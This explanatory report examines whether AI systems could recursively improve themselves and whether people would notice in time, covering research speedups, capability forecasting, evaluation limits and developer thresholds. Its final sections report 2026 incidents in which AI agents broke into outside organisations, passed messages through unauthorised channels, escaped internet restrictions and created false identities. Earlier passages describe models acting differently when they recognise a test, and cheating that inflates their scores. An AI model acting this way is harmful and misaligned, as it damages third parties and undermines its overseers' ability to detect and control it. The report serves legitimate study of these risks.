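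The leading laboratories intend self-improvement, so only its pace could still be accidental. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can pass the threshold together even when none has passed it alone. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Alone, each laboratory is below the threshold of 1, and its managers could truthfully say that their own feedback loop is dying out. But each improvement leads to 1.1 others in total, so the two laboratories together are above the threshold. Burtsev adds that this can happen before anyone sees progress accelerate.

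Two companies that announce "recursive self-improvement" as their goal could also mean very different things by it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous improvement or for faster-than-exponential growth.

According to Weston and Foerster's list of deliberate work on self-improvement, developers now routinely have models write their own training data and judge their own answers. Models that change their own code or design are at an early stage. A system that designs a series of ever more capable successors is still, in their words, a "theoretical vision". They would rather have people and AI do the research together, because they think that would be safer and faster.

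The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues published in 2025, is one of the best-known programs that rewrite themselves on purpose. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and simple tools for running commands and editing files. The agent looks at the record of a task it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new version then takes a programming test. If it still works, it goes into an archive, and the program picks an agent from the archive to modify next. The program is more likely to pick high scorers, but it sometimes picks weaker agents because a change that does not help immediately can lead to one that does.

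The first agent solved 20 per cent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The later agents had better editing tools and tried several solutions before choosing one.

To test whether the self-rewriting mattered, the researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench. The 11-point difference is some evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents, and not only at fixing software. But the language model's weights, the test and the rules for choosing from the archive all stayed fixed. The researchers also had to build the archive, which protects against bad changes, and an accidental process would lack that protection.

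Most research of this kind gives even less evidence that improvement compounds. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60 per cent tested the final system on tasks not used to select it. Only 22 per cent checked the results of two or more complete runs, so in the others a single lucky run might explain the gain.

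Chen and colleagues want researchers who claim that an improver has itself got better to give an early and a late version of it the same starting system and the same budget, then see which produces the better successor. Only four of the 26 studies that make this claim include the comparison. A system can also accumulate apparent improvements for a long time without getting better. Chen and colleagues mention a robot whose changes to its own skills kept passing their tests, although it never managed the task it was supposed to learn.

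### How much AI has sped up AI research

In the 2013 conversation, Steinhardt expected AI below human level to have little effect on later AI. On one reading he was clearly wrong. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. In September Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out with only high-level human supervision. The index rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

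Anthropic produced both figures about itself and used its own models for the index's ratings. Neither figure measures the speed of progress. If an assistant writes 80 per cent of the code and engineers spend the time they save checking it, the next model may not arrive any earlier. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic did not find a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. Steinhardt's view therefore still has some merit if by "effect" he meant a large change in pace.

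OpenAI's figures are similarly mixed. The company said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours.

Outside tests suggest that AI is much better at the engineering part of research than at the rest. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers, so the answers could not be in the training data. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results they were shown. The study covers only two cases, and the original authors may have judged an approach harshly because it differed from their own.

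METR ran a test with a clearer measure of success, based on a competition to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Programmers had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further one per cent improvement took people about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, according to the AI news site The Decoder. METR then let six AI models start from a recent record and spend up to $10,000 on computing, but they made only small contributions. Starting there was hard because competitors had already found the easy improvements, but a self-improving system would also spend most of its time working after the easy improvements were gone.

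People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put the benefit of AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. In a 2025 experiment with tools that are now old, experienced programmers finished their work more slowly when they could use AI, but believed they were working faster.

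Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, have made the most careful attempt to work out whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year, so they take the returns to research to be 1.
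2. In past models, each one per cent rise in effective computing power went with a rise of about 0.065 points on the index.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, one extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the upgrade would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. To estimate the actual benefit, Cunningham and colleagues started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's engineers had become four times as productive over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9 per cent. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and engineering is only part of research, so the actual benefit is probably below 9 per cent.

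By this calculation, AI progress is not yet accelerating itself, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the returns to research were 1.4 instead of 1, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 11. The benefit per point has also been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In METR's note on the work, two of the economists call the estimate "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

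AI may improve faster at AI research than at other work. It might become extremely good at making training faster, which a computer can check within hours, but improve much more slowly at work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Research would then speed itself up, but for a while it would produce better scores on programming and mathematics, not the general superhuman ability that a takeoff requires.

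### What researchers expect

AI Impacts has asked many AI researchers about an intelligence explosion, most notably in surveys published in 2017 and conducted in 2023. It asked how likely technological progress was to become more than ten times faster within five years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that the answers stayed fairly stable between surveys. This is a little surprising, because language models transformed the field in those years. Perhaps the question is too remote from researchers' daily work for new results to change their answers. The question also covers only the period after machines have surpassed people at every task, so the answers don't show whether acceleration could start earlier.

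In a smaller exercise in 2025, METR asked for the chance that the growth rate of effective computing power (chips and software together) would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. In May 2026, Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance to a different event, that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help.

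Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a language model can easily produce large numbers of both.

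Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers said they discuss the subject regularly and their managers encourage it. They have also watched their systems overcome supposed limits one after another. A doctoral student said academics who raise the subject risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

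Either group could be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to take jobs at AI companies, and those companies have investors to impress. Academics gain respect by criticising, and most of them do not see the newest systems before release. The sample can't be used to estimate how common each view is, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, looked for those who had written or thought about the subject, and found ten of the 25 in the sample through personal contacts and recommendations.

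Self-improvement seemed much more gradual to one of the company researchers, who disliked how people usually talk about it, as something "that's not happening today, but one day somebody will try it".

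## Would researchers notice in time?

Field and colleagues report that the researcher who found self-improvement to be gradual also expected people to be able to observe it. Karnofsky and Christiano made a similar assumption when they argued that weaker versions would come before dangerous ones. But gradual progress would serve as a warning only if a laboratory knew roughly what its next system would be able to do, or found out soon after training it, and if its staff noticed when a system did something they didn't intend.

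### Predicting the next model's abilities

Developers are good at predicting how well a larger language model will guess the next word. Its average error falls smoothly as they add weights, data and computing power, so they can estimate that error from much smaller models. They have a harder time predicting from the error how well the model will do arithmetic or find a fault in a program.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On a test of simple arithmetic, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion weights, when scores jumped. For Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion.

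Experts also underestimated what larger models could do. In one test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Brown and colleagues thought the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and suggested trying a different kind of model. Google later beat chance with a larger model of much the same kind.

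If abilities can appear without warning, a laboratory might train a slightly larger model than its last one and get a self-improver, as in scenario A. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and it earns a point only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, its chance of scoring is

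pᴸ

The table shows what happens as p improves.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If the steps of a task are independent, a model that improves from 90 to 99 per cent accuracy per step raises its success rate on ten-step tasks from 35 to 90 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the steps in a real task are not independent, but they found the predicted pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave credit for answers that were nearly right, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models did slightly better than chance. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under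 just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. They found that on six of the tests the models' underlying predictions were improving even while the scores stayed near chance. But they could not tell from this when the scores would rise.

The reply is therefore less comforting than it sounds. A research project is a long task, and a half-working result is often useless. In the table's last column, a model goes from finishing about a third of its projects to nearly all of them while its accuracy per step rises by less than one percentage point. Someone who only counted finished projects would have been surprised by this jump, though it could have been predicted from the accuracy per step and the number of steps in a project.

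Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks hundreds of times on the same addition problems, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. They then tested the networks on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that did well and one that failed, with few in between. The groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size, but a single series of increasingly large networks could still improve suddenly.

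Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a small language model that they partly reset and retrained 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. Nobody trains the largest models 80 times, because one run costs too much. A laboratory that trains one model of each size might therefore, by chance, get a small model without an ability and then a larger one with it, with no warning in between. Researchers don't know whether the largest models vary this much, and in the experiment the larger of two language models learned the skill every time.

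Recent attempts to forecast test scores have had mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them as the model's next-word error fell. On the others, scores jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. Changing the text used to measure the error could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

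Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, were more successful because they asked an easier question. They used thousands of models to estimate the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of computing, rather than predicting one model's score. On four of six tests, the estimates held up well for models released later. In mathematics, they were repeatedly too low, as developers found better ways to train models after the main training run. Zhang and colleagues add that a new kind of training method could raise the best achievable score on any test.

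That exception is a problem because a self-improving system would presumably involve a new method, and mathematics is closer to AI research than most of the other tests are. There is also no standard test for self-improvement, so forecasters have no score to predict. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes predicting test scores reliably as a challenge.

Outsiders are in a worse position than developers to notice a takeoff. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training computing and a measurement of how long a task they can do. None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a computing estimate. Costa chose the systems himself, and the list is not complete, but outsiders have very little data for comparing ability with training computing in the newest models.

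### Measuring a model after training

If researchers can't predict a model's abilities, they can still test it. The best-known measure of ability on long tasks is the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. An AI system then tries each task six times. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts it would succeed half the time.

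METR's measurements work only if some tasks are too hard for the system. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its estimates were already imprecise before then. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the range of uncertainty ran from 5 hours, about a morning's work, to 66 hours, more than a week's work.

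Errors in the figures for how long tasks take humans add to the uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might reduce the time horizons of leading models by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 per cent. How METR scores cheating makes a larger difference. In June, it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours when counting attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when counting them as successes, but it did not regard either number as robust.

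Testing is also slow. METR says it normally takes at least one to two weeks to measure a system, partly because people have to check suspicious runs by hand. That is fast enough to track progress over months, but a takeoff that lasted days would be over before the results were ready.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's newer evidence in November and concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. They added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one task in which models had to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical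 arguments.

These failures are somewhat reassuring, because a system that improves itself needs to choose good research ideas as well as carry them out. The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research tasks that AI could do reliably grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart would suggest. If Naam is right, the tests are more likely to cause a false alarm than to miss a real speedup in research, but they would still be a poor guide to when one was about to happen.

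Another problem is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers weakened the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more. A model may behave better in tests without planning to deceive anyone, simply because it was rewarded for good behaviour in test-like situations.

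### Thresholds for self-improvement

The leading developers have written down in advance what they would count as dangerous progress towards self-improvement. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its own, but the 2025 versions give a good idea of what such definitions can look like.

| Developer | One threshold | Another threshold |
|---|---|---|
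| OpenAI | High: the model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Critical: the model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |
| Anthropic | The model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | The model speeds progress up dramatically, to roughly two years' worth in one year |
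| Google DeepMind | The model speeds AI progress up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | The model can replace any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

Some of these thresholds describe what a model could do, and others describe how fast research is going. Ability thresholds could give an earlier warning, but they are hard to test, since companies don't agree on what an entry-level researcher does. Speed thresholds are easier to define, but a company can measure them only after research has sped up. If progress ran at five times its old rate and OpenAI waited three months to be sure, it would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 15 months. One person interviewed by Field and colleagues thought this tension was unavoidable, because a threshold becomes less closely tied to the danger as it becomes more concrete.

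The companies mainly check these thresholds themselves. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an officer responsible for the policy decide. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that none of its three new models had reached the High threshold for self-improvement.

Outsiders have begun to get more access. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed to having independent evaluators work inside the company, and that OpenAI had pledged to do the same. In November, according to Newsroom America, METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. That would be about the level in Anthropic's second threshold from 2025. Two months earlier, Anthropic had not found a sustained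 speedup of that size. The two findings may be compatible, since the first is tentative and the second concerns only a sustained speedup, but it is worrying that people with good access could be unsure whether research was going at its normal speed or twice that.

Fewer people may be able to check for signs of takeoff in future. According to the summary of Field and colleagues' interview study, 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments increasingly to keep the most capable research systems for internal use. The detailed results are less one-sided. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep these systems internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

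Those who expected secrecy mostly thought a company would not want to help its competitors, or would need its chips for its own research. Others thought companies would have to sell their best models to satisfy investors, or that employees would leak or boast. If companies do keep their best models secret, that weakens Hanson's argument that innovations spread and rivals stay close behind. Customers and academics would also not see the weaker versions that are supposed to warn them.

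### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems repeatedly acted outside their developers' instructions during training or testing, so there is now some evidence about how quickly people notice.

The largest case began on 11 July, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. Over three days, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI didn't find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It then moved to contain them.

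METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to be keeping apart, had been exchanging messages and files through an unauthorised channel. They sent more than 70,000 in all, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. This was a striking failure of supervision, because the group was large and left a great deal of written evidence. METR used some of that evidence to reconstruct what had happened, but only after somebody knew to look.

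OpenAI took longer to notice another incident. On 18 June its agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, and OpenAI did not learn of it until August, at least six weeks later. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites during the summer.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The earliest test took place in April, up to four months before the disclosure. According to Anadolu Agency, one model released harmful software that ran on 15 computer systems. By 9 September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

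Britain's AI Security Institute, an outside body, caught another case and made it public. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that during an unusually permissive test, an Anthropic agent created false identities and tried to get a real software developer to approve malicious code. No one is known to have been harmed.

The last of OpenAI's cases happened during a training run on 20 September, when an agent got past restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI stopped the run and had described the incident publicly by 25 September, so it noticed within five days. OpenAI may have become more watchful after the summer, or this agent may have been easier to catch.

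The institute has since used a simulated network, where models could do no damage, to try to measure how often such behaviour occurs. The Next Web reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off, attacked targets it had no permission to attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. People can therefore find some of this behaviour before it affects a real organisation, if they test for it and the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

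### Stopping after noticing

The developers did stop some of their work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took a two-week pause from part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and did not start its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped testing its models' hacking abilities with outside partners, and for several weeks it paused training in the settings it considered riskiest. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever tools were involved. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which The Wall Street Journal reported had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

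The incidents of 2026 were public warnings, and companies made some sacrifices in responding to them. This supports Karnofsky's view that people would have chances to learn. But the incidents did not form the neat series of growing disasters that would have made Yudkowsky more optimistic, and the companies' pauses were short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it started the large run, and the next training incident came less than three weeks later.

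None of the systems in these cases was improving itself. They took unauthorised actions, but their weights did not change during a test. Even in the September training run, OpenAI's own program did the training. A system that secretly trained a successor would need far more computing power than an agent that sends messages, and companies track their chips because they never have enough. That should make scenario A easier to notice than some of these break-ins.

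It would be harder to notice in another respect, because no outside victim would raise the alarm if a system changed only the notes, tools and training code inside its developer's own computers. Hugging Face is a separate company with its own reasons to look for intruders, and it disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified the source. The developer's staff could still read the system's written reasoning, which is an incomplete record, or look for unexplained changes, but they would first need a reason to be suspicious. They might not have one if a patchwork reorganised itself, as in scenario B, because the changes could look like unusually good work by an assistant.

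In scenario C the agents might not break any rules. Managers would have approved the training runs and budgets, and somebody would have asked for each improvement. The pauses of 2026 followed break-ins or concern about what a model could attack, not a measurement showing that AI research had become too fast.
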